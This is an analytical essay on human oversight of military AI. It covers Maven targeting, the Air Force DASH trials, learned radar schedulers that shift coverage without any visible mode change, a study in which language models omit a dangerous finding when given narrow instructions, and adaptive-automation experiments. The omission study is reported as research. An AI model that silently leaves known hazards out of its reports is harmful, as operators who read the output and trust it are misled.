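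The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to bring Maven into use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents that process as a success for cooperation between the military and technology companies. The best-known claim about how much work Maven saves comes from the corps's exercises. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 20 soldiers using Maven were about as efficient as the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war.

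Even if that figure is right, it is hard to attribute a hundredfold saving to AI, because an exercise is easier than a war and communications and databases had also improved over about two decades. The comparison is about efficiency and gives no error rate for either group. Some of the 2,000 people probably also checked one another's work, and a smaller staff can lose those checks while processing the same number of targets.

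Officers expect the number of targets to grow as well. Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands an Army task force in Europe, said that a campaign there might involve 1,500 targets a day, a number he called "beyond the human scope." The remark, reported by the news website Dagens, concerned an experimental Army program and not Maven, but applying his figure to a staff of 20 gives a rough idea of how much time there would be for review. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift with no breaks or other duties, they would have 9.6 minutes of one person's time for each target. If a second person checked every target, each of the two would have less than five minutes. A staff of 2,000 working the same shift would have 16 hours of one person's time per target.

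Pickler proposes more automation. The alternatives are to hire many more analysts or attack fewer targets. The Army says analysts review the software's output at several stages, and it wants the software to agree with them in as many as 90% to 95% of cases. At 1,500 targets a day, that would still leave 75 to 150 disagreements to settle. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it rises both when the software improves and when tired analysts start accepting whatever it suggests. To tell these apart, the Army would need to have some analysts judge a sample of targets without seeing the software's answers, then compare both sets of answers with what was really there.

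### Making each check quicker

Operators can check more options if each check takes less time. The 2026 counter-drone paper proposes a track display that could make checking easier by showing how old and uncertain each track is. An operator could look quickly at a fresh track that several sensors support and spend longer on an old one.

If the display's one-step access to the sensor view cut the average check from a minute to 20 seconds, an operator in DASH 2 could have examined nine options per problem instead of three. That saving is a guess, because the paper proposes these features without establishing how much time they save. The paper also suggests measuring the time to verify a target, which is $c$ in the formula above. With that number, the Air Force could calculate how many proposals a crew can review, and then decide how many the software should show.

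The same approach could extend to recommendations. Next to each suggested weapon, the system could show the age of the target's last position and the source of its identification, and let the operator open the weather forecast with one action. This would help less with the ranking, since an operator can open the evidence only for options that appear on the screen.

### How the trials tested the software

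The Air Force ran the trials, scored them and announced the results, mostly through its own press office. DefenseScoop and The War Zone added detail, including the mistakes, but got their figures from the same officers. The releases leave out who judged an answer valid and by what standard. They also give few of the numbers needed to judge the results, such as how many runs each tool had or how much the crews differed.

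The design of the first round probably made the software look more helpful than it was. Crews always worked without it before working with it, so they had more practice by the time they used it. The experimenters could have reduced this effect by having half the crews start with the software. In several rounds, developers also sat beside or directly behind the battle managers and changed the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to build software, but a crew in service will not have a programmer there to explain an odd result.

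Mohan said the tools in DASH 2 sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. The Air Force has not reported how many of these errors battle managers caught or approved. In MASH, battle managers were asked to look for weaknesses in the software's reasoning. People asked to find faults will look harder than people who have received good answers for months, so even a high detection rate in MASH would be weak evidence that battle managers catch errors in routine use.

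Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, meaning none of the false or irrelevant output that language models can produce. The strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs the team checked. If they checked 300 at random and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 60 hallucinations in 6,000 outputs.

Operators' trust grew during DASH 3, according to Henley. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her trust seems well judged, because she expected to correct them. Operators can also trust an AI too little. The War Zone recalls a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

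Conditions in the DASH 3 simulation changed less than they would in a war. The simulation did not include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) reports that a further DASH in July 2026 included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. This is a better test, since a tool that keeps to the old rules would give advice that looks normal but is no longer allowed. The release does not give the result, but it quotes the lead researcher, Elizabeth Frost, as saying, without figures, that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. A photograph in the release shows her colleagues analysing workload data from the event.

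None of the releases mentions a failed sensor, a deliberately planted error or a tool that stopped working partway through a run. A tool failure could matter a great deal, because a headquarters used to the faster pace will send more work. Suppose taskings arrive at five an hour, which Sochia's team could manage with the software. If the software fails, the team is back to one an hour, and the backlog grows by four every hour. The team may also be out of practice at planning by hand, and it would have to start with plans the software had drafted and nobody had fully worked through. Laboratory experiments on shifting work between people and machines have examined this kind of failure.

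The Air Force could test it with little extra work, because the July 2026 trial already had software that assessed the crews' performance as they worked. In some runs, the experimenters could put an invalid option at the top of the list and count how many crews approved it. In others, they could switch the tool off without warning and time how long the crew took to produce its next valid plan.

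## Software that decides where the sensors look

In the DASH trials, the software proposed actions and a person chose among them. Operators can rarely make that choice in sensor management, because the software may redirect a sensor many times a second. Decisions about where to look also come before all the others, so if a radar does not look at an area, the system has no detection to fuse or track to display, and the operator has nothing to question.

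A multifunction radar is the clearest example. It steers its beam electronically, so one antenna can search for new objects, follow known ones and check identities, switching between these jobs almost instantly. The three jobs share the antenna's time, so more time on one leaves less for the others.

### Fixed priorities

The simplest scheduler serves tasks in a fixed order and gives search whatever time is left. Suppose that updating a track takes 30 milliseconds and one complete search of the sky takes 4.2 seconds of antenna time. A radar that updates ten tracks every second has 700 milliseconds left over, so it completes a search every 6 seconds. With 30 tracks, it has only 100 milliseconds left over, and each search takes 42 seconds.

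The rule has not changed, but a new aircraft could now stay undetected for much longer. An operator who knew the rule could work this out from the number of tracks, but probably couldn't do so while handling 30 tracks.

### Weighing tasks by expected information

Newer schedulers compare tasks by how much each would reduce uncertainty. Let $U_k$ be the uncertainty about task $k$, such as the position of a tracked aircraft or whether a sector is empty, and let $U_k'(a)$ be the uncertainty left after schedule $a$. The scheduler looks for

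$$\max_a \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[U_k - U_k'(a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k t_k(a) \le T.$$

Here $w_k$ is the mission priority of the task, $t_k(a)$ is the time the schedule gives it, and $T$ is the total time available. *Split-Aperture Phased Array Radar Resource Management for Tracking Tasks* (2025) uses a similar objective in which the weights add up to one, so raising one task's priority requires lowering another's.

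The empty parts of the screen are where this matters most to an operator. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a sector contains an object, and that each look finds an object that is there with probability 0.2. After $n$ looks that find nothing, the chance that one is there is

$$P_n = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8^n}{0.1 \times 0.8^n + 0.9}.$$

The chance that a target is present but undetected is 8.2% after one empty look and 3.5% after five, and it takes 11 empty looks to fall below 1%. A display that draws only tracks shows the same blank space there in every case.

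The scheduler distinguishes between the sectors. If it measures uncertainty in bits, one more look is worth about 0.061 bits in the sector that has had one look and 0.035 bits in the sector that has had five, assuming no false alarms. With equal weights, the scheduler points the radar at the first sector. If someone doubles the second sector's weight, the weighted value of a look there rises to 0.070, and the scheduler points the radar there instead.

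Tracking uses the same radar time as searching. A measurement as precise as the current track halves the track's variance, which gains 0.5 bits of information, about eight times the gain from the better of the two search looks. If both kinds of gain were weighted equally, the radar would keep refining tracks of known aircraft and hardly search for new ones. This helps to explain the complaint in *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) that it is "not very clear what maximising the information gain means in practice."

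Some researchers choose quantities that are easier to interpret. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) selects actions to reduce position errors, missed objects and false tracks. *PMBM filter with partially grid-based birth model with applications in sensor management* (2021) uses one user-defined weight to balance tracking against search. A commander can more easily discuss how many missed aircraft are tolerable than how many bits of information to collect. But these schedulers may plan several steps ahead, in which case even an operator who knows the weights may not see why the radar looked where it did.

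### Learned schedulers

In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries schedules in a simulator, and training adjusts it to produce schedules that score higher. Designers decide how schedules are scored, but they don't write the rule the network learns for choosing them.

In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026) trained two such schedulers for a simulated radar that could follow up to five targets. In each 2.5-second cycle, the scheduler decided how long the radar would spend on each target, and the radar used the remaining time to search. The score penalized uncertain tracks and undetected targets. They compared the trained schedulers with two simple rules and with a program that solved an optimization problem in every cycle.

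| Scheduler | Overall score (nearer zero is better) | Average time to start a track |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sets all times together | −19,000 | 6.0 s |
| Network that sets one target's time at a time | −19,600 | 7.8 s |
| Equal time for each target | −24,200 | 10.5 s |
| Time in proportion to distance | −19,400 | 14.7 s |
| Optimization in every cycle | −18,200 | 20.3 s |

The networks started tracks soonest because they searched more when they had few targets to follow. The optimizer scored best overall, but it needed full knowledge of the environment and took 5.4 milliseconds per decision, versus 1.9 for the networks.

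Chance probably accounts for part of the differences in the average time to start a track. The last three schedulers reserved the same share of time for search whenever they had targets to follow, yet their averages ranged from 10.5 to 20.3 seconds. The test also used only slow targets, which moved at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, about walking pace.

A more basic limitation is that the targets the radar has missed can be counted only in simulation. In operation, the network's inputs are the weighted uncertainty of the existing tracks, the times it last chose and a penalty term for using too much time. None of these would show that undetected aircraft had become more common than in training, so the network would keep its learned balance between search and tracking.

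Ewers, Cormack and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three networks to point a simulated fighter aircraft's radar. Training rewarded looks that reduced the uncertainty of tracks or covered a direction the radar had not scanned recently. Over 100 simulations, the best network averaged a track uncertainty of 391 on the paper's scale, compared with 574 for a plain line-by-line scan. The other two networks did worse than the plain scan, at 727 and 765. Results varied so much between simulations that even the best network's lead is uncertain. The plain scan was the best at searching, and the networks searched about as well as a program that picked directions at random.

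### How coverage shifts without a new mode

When the Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing, the crew could at least connect the change to the landing. A scheduler can shift coverage through ordinary calculation, when nothing has happened that anyone would announce.

In one test by Lu and colleagues, for example, the radar had to protect a site. A target more than 10 kilometres from both the radar and the site had a weight of 1. At 10 kilometres from either, the weight jumped to 5, and it rose to as much as 10 as the target came closer. The network gave targets with higher weights more time and searched less. The software used estimated distances, so measurement error alone could switch a target near the boundary between weights of 1 and 5.

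In another test, the researchers made measurements noisier in two areas without telling the network. The network gave more time to targets in those areas because their tracks had become less certain. This is a sensible response, but it means interference in one place can weaken the search everywhere else.

In the paper's radar equation, signal strength is proportional to the time the beam spends in a direction and falls with the fourth power of distance. Halving the search time cuts the range at which the radar has a given chance of detecting an object by about 16%, and the area it covers that well by about 29%. The beam still sweeps the full circle, and an operator watching the screen would see no difference.

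Losing a platform can have a larger effect. Suppose three aircraft share 12 sectors and each makes one look per second, again with a 0.2 chance of finding an object that is there. The table shows what happens after one aircraft drops out.

| Arrangement | Time between looks | Chance of missing an object for 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft, all sectors equal | 4 s | 26% |
| Two aircraft, all sectors equal | 6 s | 41% |
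| Two aircraft, six priority sectors keep their old rate | 4 s in those six | 26% |
| | 12 s in the other six | 64% |

The operator would probably know that an aircraft had gone, and the display might mark it. But unless the display also shows how the software divided the remaining looks, the operator can't tell that half the sectors have kept their coverage while the other half have lost two-thirds of theirs.

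These shifts can all happen without a change of mode in the usual sense, because the software may stay in "automatic" throughout. Training operators to check the mode label would therefore not help. The shifts still affect operators much as an indirect mode change does, because a blank sector no longer means what it did before.

### Why experience goes out of date

An operator who has watched a radar for months learns, perhaps unconsciously, that aircraft in the north usually appear within a few seconds, so a blank northern sector seems safe. If the software starts looking there a third as often, a blank sector becomes much weaker evidence of safety. The operator has no reason to notice this, because the screen does not show the aircraft that the radar has missed. Pilots who are mistaken about the mode eventually see their aircraft do something odd, but a radar operator may see nothing unusual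 until something appears at close range.

Even with a complete record of the misses, an operator would correct the belief slowly. To be reasonably sure that the miss rate had risen from 26% to 64%, the operator would need to know which of about a dozen objects in that sector had been missed.

Retraining makes sensor coverage harder to predict. A priority change leaves the formula for allocating coverage intact, so someone who knows the weights can predict roughly where coverage will go. A retrained network may respond differently to the same tracks, priorities and aircraft. Months of watching the old version help an operator predict the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and the operator can't establish that by watching the old version alone.

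Networks with similar overall test scores can still track differently. The two networks that Lu and colleagues trained for the same objective scored within about 3% of each other, yet one took 30% longer on average to start a track. The three networks of Ewers and colleagues searched almost equally well, but their average track uncertainty differed by a factor of almost two. These networks differed in design or learning method, so the gap after a routine update to a single product might be smaller. But an update could still change coverage without changing the overall score, which developers are most likely to compare.

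Updates may also have to be frequent. The fusion researcher Wolfgang Koch told Dickmann (2026) that military systems have little training data and need continuous retraining to keep their performance from declining. A developer who stops retraining avoids one kind of surprise but lets the model become outdated. Formal searches for mode confusion offer limited help, because an analyst would have to approximate the network's rules again after each retraining.

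### When a narrow task hides a hazard

Software can also leave out something that the sensors have recorded. Shin's *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* tested this with language and vision models in June 2026. The idea comes from experiments on human attention, in which people counting basketball passes often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

The main test used 64 invented descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received every description with each of three instructions. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.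 When he told them to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the dangerous finding in any case.

The first comparison shows that the models could report the finding, so the omissions came from the instruction. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases, so an evaluation that scored only the work-up would have rated it highly. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios. It also appeared in an image test, where both GPT-4o models counted ribs but never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto the lung.

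Shin then ran 24 of the scan descriptions on three larger models. Under either narrow instruction, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. Size and reasoning ability therefore did not determine whether a model reported the finding, and changing the model could stop a system from volunteering warnings. Small changes in the request also affected the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 never mentioned the danger when asked one question about the nodule, but mentioned it in 88% of cases when asked three.

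One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule was just following its instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions. The objection is a reasonable defence of the model, but it matters less to an operator who reads the output without having written the prompt, and who may assume there are no other hazards because none are mentioned.

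The study is clearly limited as evidence about sensor systems because its scenarios were artificial and included no radar or fused picture. The two small language models that judged the answers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. The main results did not change when Shin rescored Claude Haiku's answers with GPT-4o mini as the only judge, but GPT-4o mini still helped judge its own answers. Empty replies left only nine usable pairs for GPT-5 on the work-up instruction.

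Shin also tried a remedy in which a second model checked the same description for omissions. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases without one. With samples this small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the false-alert rate could be anywhere from 3% to 32%. A second model might catch a hazard that the first one left out of a report on a camera image. But it could not recover an aircraft from a sector the radar never scanned, so it would also need the record of where the sensors had looked.

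### Koch's requirements

Koch is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute. Koch (2023), in *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion*, sets three requirements for such systems:

1. People must be mentally and emotionally able to master every situation.
2. Engineers must find technical design principles that make it easier to use AI responsibly where ethical questions arise.
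3. Human decision makers must always have full superiority of information, decision-making and options for action.

In the opinion essay *Information Fusion for Defence*, Koch (2024) argues that commanders need reliable pictures of the situation and also insight into what those pictures lack, which he calls the "known unknowns." He doubts that anyone can deliver full explainability. In his view, some combat decisions will have to be automatic, so people must consciously choose in advance to use such a system and set its parameters, and an operator must still be able to overrule it.

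His point about known unknowns applies to the two blank sectors. The scheduler can tell 3.5% from 8.2%, but the operator won't know about the difference unless the display shows it. The right to overrule the scheduler has the same weakness, because an operator won't order another look at a sector that seems to have had plenty of looks already.

The third requirement cannot be met literally when the operator knows the situation only through the software. A workable version would require that the operator can always find out what the software has not observed. Koch gives no thresholds for any of the three requirements, so a buyer could not use them as written to accept or reject a system. His call for continuous retraining can also conflict with the first, because each update can make what an operator has learned less useful.

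Koch offers a partial solution in the interview with Dickmann. He prefers mathematical models to learned ones wherever experts can already describe the problem precisely. A scheduler designed this way would keep the weighted objective as an explicit formula and use learning for narrower jobs, such as interpreting complex signals. Operators could then study the rule, which would not change when developers retrained the other parts.

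### Showing what the radar has covered

The most direct remedy is a map of where the sensors have looked. Much of the data already exists, because the networks that Ewers and colleagues trained receive an image of where the radar has scanned, in which older scans count for less. A designer could show the operator a similar image.

Time since the last look is the simplest thing to show, but it can rank sectors wrongly. Suppose an object enters each sector with a probability of 1% per minute and none leave. Two minutes after its fifth empty look, the well-searched sector has a 5.4% chance of containing something. The other sector has an 8.2% chance immediately after its single look, but a display of time alone would make it appear safer. After ten minutes without another look, the well-searched sector's chance has risen to 12.7%, so the number of past looks alone can also rank sectors wrongly.

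A map of the calculated probability would combine both, but its values would depend on the assumed detection rate. If rain cut the chance of detection per look from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance that an object was present after five empty looks would be 7.9%, but a map that still assumed 0.2 would show 3.5%. Neither of the two studies of learned schedulers tested a coverage map with operators.

### Limiting and previewing changes

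Designers can also limit how far coverage may shift. Lu and colleagues cap the share of time spent on tracking, but the cap applies to the total over many cycles, so a single cycle may still leave little time for search. A maximum time between looks at each sector would keep coverage closer to what the operator expects.

In the example with two remaining aircraft, a maximum interval of 8 seconds between looks would raise the priority sectors' interval from 4 to 4.8 seconds. The chance of missing an object for 24 seconds would rise from 26% to 33% in the priority sectors and fall from 64% to 51% in the others. But if a second aircraft dropped out, keeping to the 8-second limit in the low-priority sectors would mean looking at the priority sectors only once every 24 seconds. The software would then have to relax the limit, and it should tell the operator when it does.

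A preview would show the new coverage before a change took effect. In a 2024 essay, Koch similarly calls for automated functions that quickly calculate the probable consequences of each option and present them clearly. The computation need not take long. At 1.9 milliseconds per decision, a network like those of Lu and colleagues could choose its next ten minutes of schedules in under half a second, plus the time to simulate the traffic. A preview suits a planned change of priorities, but when a platform suddenly drops out, the software has to reallocate at once and can only report what it has done.

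Researchers have tested a related idea with operators of unmanned vehicles rather than radars. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, observe that planning software typically considers only the variables its designers chose at the start, with set weights. Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, analysed two experiments in which people could change the scheduler's objective while it was running. An operator who changes a weight at least knows that priorities have shifted, but this does not help with shifts caused by interference, a lost aircraft or a retrained network, which are the most likely to surprise operators.

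### Explaining and approving learned schedulers

Explanations might help operators understand a network that has no written rule. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025), Lu, Gursoy and colleagues fitted a simple formula to a learned scheduler's behaviour around each situation to identify which inputs mattered most. Their improved method had an average error of 1.95, compared with 2.27 for the standard one. The paper gives no unit, but if the error is in seconds, like the predicted times, it is very large for a 2.5-second cycle.

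The explanatory formula also scored slightly higher than the network when the researchers let it run the radar. This is a poor sign for the explanation, because a formula that performs differently from the network is not describing the same behaviour. Each explanation took 1.7 seconds, and none of the measures involved an operator.

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations with people, using a learned program that played a game. Their display used a picture to show how well the program was likely to do in the current situation and similar ones, and explained the picture in words. Users trusted and accepted the program more when they had the display. Greater trust is only useful if the program is reliable, and an operator who trusts a scheduler more may check the blank sectors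 less. A better measure would be whether people can predict where the radar will look next.

Approval of updates would address retraining more directly. Koch told Dickmann that developers should consider approval and certification from the start, and that one major German drone programme had failed because of these issues. He wants standards that make training data traceable, assign responsibility for it and protect it from contamination. These measures would help an investigator find out why a model had changed, but they would not show an operator what had changed.

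The approving authority could run the old and new versions of the software on the same recorded traffic and compare the time between looks in every sector. Suppose the average stays at 6 seconds but the interval in the north rises from 4 to 12 seconds. The update would pass a rule based on the average, but a sector-by-sector comparison would reveal the change, so the authority could reject the update or teach operators about the change before they use it. The comparison covers only the recorded situations, so the recordings would need to include lost aircraft, interference and sudden changes of priority. No source described here has tested with operators whether such teaching helps them notice when coverage is thin.

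## Experiments on shifting work between operator and machine

Some systems change how much of the work they do, unlike a radar scheduler, which does the same job however it divides the antenna's time. For example, software might take over a pilot's radio calls during a busy approach and return them once the pilot has time. Researchers call this adaptive automation if the system makes the change and adaptable automation if the operator does.

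Interest in both came from disappointment with fixed designs. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety to designers who set its type and level in advance. A level high enough for an attack leaves the operator with little to do on a quiet watch, but a lower level may leave too much to do during the attack. Changing the level during the task could avoid both problems, but the operator then also has to keep track of which tasks the machine is doing.

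### What triggers an adaptive change

The simplest trigger for shifting work is an event, such as the number of tracks passing a limit. Operators can learn such a rule, but it doesn't depend on how well they are coping. A system can instead monitor their performance and take over work when they miss signals or respond slowly, but by then they are already struggling. Physiological measures such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity might give earlier warning.

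*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes adaptive automation as a control loop. Software estimates how much mental capacity the operator has left, compares it with the demands of incoming tasks, and allocates the tasks to avoid overload and underload. The paper reports that in air traffic management, automation triggered by EEG recordings of brain activity can significantly reduce workload in demanding periods and improve performance.

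Such signals are hard to use outside an experiment. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, says that models trained on some operators often fail on others. Even a fairly accurate detector would trigger many unnecessary interventions. Suppose that it checks once a minute and is right 85% of the time, and that the operator is overloaded for six minutes in an hour. It would detect about five of those minutes but also report overload in about eight of the other 54, so about 60% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

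Workload may also be the wrong thing to measure, because it can be normal when an operator has lost track of the situation. A trigger based on situation awareness would be more useful, but tests of awareness such as SAGAT interrupt the task. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) is part of the research on estimating awareness without this interruption.

### Calling a play

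With adaptable automation, operators need a quick way to say what they want done. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's Playbook borrows its method from team sports, where a captain calls a named play and the players already know most of the details. Each play is a template for a task, divided into smaller tasks. The operator can call a play with one command or also specify some of the steps and limits, and the software plans the rest. Designers call this type of system a delegation interface.

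A radar operator might, for example, call a play named "watch the north." With no further instructions, the software would choose the beam times itself. If the operator also required a look at every northern sector at least once every eight seconds, the software would have to plan within that limit or report that it could not. The level of automation therefore depends on how much the operator leaves to the software, and can differ from one call to the next.

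Someone has to write the plays in advance, and an unforeseen situation may not fit any of them. Delegation also requires operators to recognize when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they judge their own performance and workload. It also cites a finding that adaptable automation improved overall performance only to a limited extent.

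### More automation and harder failures

Adding automation may harm performance later, no matter who makes the change. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant automating later stages of the task or giving the software more authority within a stage.

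The meta-analysis measured each effect with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings:

$$\tau = \text{share of pairs in the same order} - \text{share of pairs in the opposite order}.$$

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.51 means the more automated of two systems had the higher score in about 75% of comparisons.

| Measure | Average tau | Comparisons in which more automation went with a higher value |
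|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 75% |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 33% |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 38% |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 35% |

Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not its size, so a value of −0.34 could mean that operators recovered a second later or a minute later. Results also varied between experiments. One showed no effect on any measure, while in another every increase in automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure.

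The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the other results are less certain. The researchers predicted the direction of each effect and used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in that direction. On these tests, the losses in failure performance and situation awareness were significant at the 5% level, but neither would have been significant on a two-tailed test. The fall in workload was not significant even at the 10% level. The result on failure performance came from only nine experiments.

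The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. But the failures in this part of the meta-analysis were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. They could hardly miss that the automation had stopped, whereas the crew of the Royal Majesty kept receiving plausible positions after the satellite signal was lost. The result is therefore better evidence of how well people take over than of whether they notice incorrect information, and only weak evidence that sensor fusion, which only analyses information, is fairly safe.

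### Does the effect hold for experts?

Most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Crews with more automation did not handle failures significantly worse, and their situation awareness was better on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

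Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the automation kept working, and working automation may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that higher automation did leave them less involved.

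The reply shows that the simulator study could not refute the lumberjack effect, but does not establish that the effect applies to experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work and that the question remains open. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-offs as clear, which is more confident than this exchange justifies.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments cannot predict performance in complex systems. If they are right, the same caution applies to predicting what would happen in a cockpit or an air-defence battery from their own results in one simulated plant.

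### Timing and transfers of control

The meta-analysis compared fixed degrees of automation, whereas David Kaber and Mica Endsley varied the level and timing of automation in a 2004 experiment with a simulated control task. The level mainly affected performance and situation awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload. Longer periods of modest automation may therefore do more to relieve an operator than a short period of full automation.

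Research on people who supervise several drones has examined the transfer of control itself. Vogl and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) in which abrupt transfers disrupted communication and coordination. They also cite a review by Chen and Barnes (2014) as evidence that forced transfers raised workload and reduced trust, even when the automation performed well. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that a drone route-planning experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) conflicts with the lumberjack effect.

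Which tasks the operator keeps may matter as much as how many are automated. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This supports leaving weapon release to the pilot for reasons of performance as well as responsibility. It does not show that the pilot could detect a wrong identification, which would have been a more important test for a Patriot crew.

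### Twenty-four Army aviators

Vogl and colleagues varied both whether adaptive automation explained itself and whether it needed the pilot's consent. Their 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, each pilot kept a moving circle on a target, responded to warning lights, changed radio settings on request and balanced the fuel in two tanks.

The software could take over any of these tasks, with a target score of 80% on most of them, about as good as a novice or slightly better. It estimated the pilots' workload rather than measuring it, using a model that gave a score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. It could look five seconds ahead because it had the script. When the score rose above a red line, the software selected the task whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a green line, it selected a task to return.

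In the forced condition, the software made these changes itself and the pilot could not reverse them. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. Voluntary control falls between adaptive and adaptable automation, since the software determined when to make a suggestion. The transparent and opaque displays both had switches for the automation, but only the transparent display had a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds.

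Each pilot flew all four combinations in varying order, spending ten minutes on each. The table shows average results. In the middle five rows, higher numbers mean better performance or awareness.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
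| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Communications score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Comprehension and projection are SAGAT scores for understanding the current situation and predicting what comes next.

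### A conclusion that contradicts the data

The report's main conclusion about displays is that transparency increased workload. Its combined measure of workload differed significantly between the displays, which accounted for 35% of the relevant variation (eta squared = 0.35). But the display had no significant effect on the pilots' own reports of workload, either in ratings during each run or in the questionnaire afterward, or on their heart rhythm or pupil size.

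The difference came mainly from multitasking efficiency (effect size 0.92) and the warning-light score (0.46). The report says transparency made both worse, but the averages it gives are better for both with the transparent display. The researchers had reversed the signs of these scores so that higher values would always mean more workload, and they may have misread the reversed numbers.

The situation awareness results contain a similar contradiction. The report says opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection, but the averages support this only for comprehension, at 0.78 for opaque displays and 0.70 for transparent ones. Projection was more than twice as good with transparent displays, at 0.63 compared with 0.29, and the researchers had not reversed that score. The transparent, forced condition had the highest projection score, although the report ranks it worst overall.

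The published averages, if correct, suggest that transparent displays helped pilots manage several tasks and predict events without noticeably increasing their workload, though comprehension was somewhat worse. On those figures, the study gives no good reason to prefer opaque displays. However, the transparent panel also gave pilots some control over how the software made its decisions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of information from the effect of control.

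### What consent changed

The results for voluntary control are more consistent. Average comprehension was 0.84 when pilots decided and 0.64 when the software did, with an effect size of 0.63. Communications scores were 69 and 44 respectively, with an effect size of 0.65. Letting pilots decide made no significant difference to the combined workload measure or to their own workload ratings.

Part of the gain in comprehension may have come from one question, which asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had operated the switches themselves would remember this better. Knowing it protects against mode confusion, but it is narrower than understanding the whole situation. Scores for perception, the ability to report what was currently on the screen, were also slightly lower under voluntary control (0.56 compared with 0.64).

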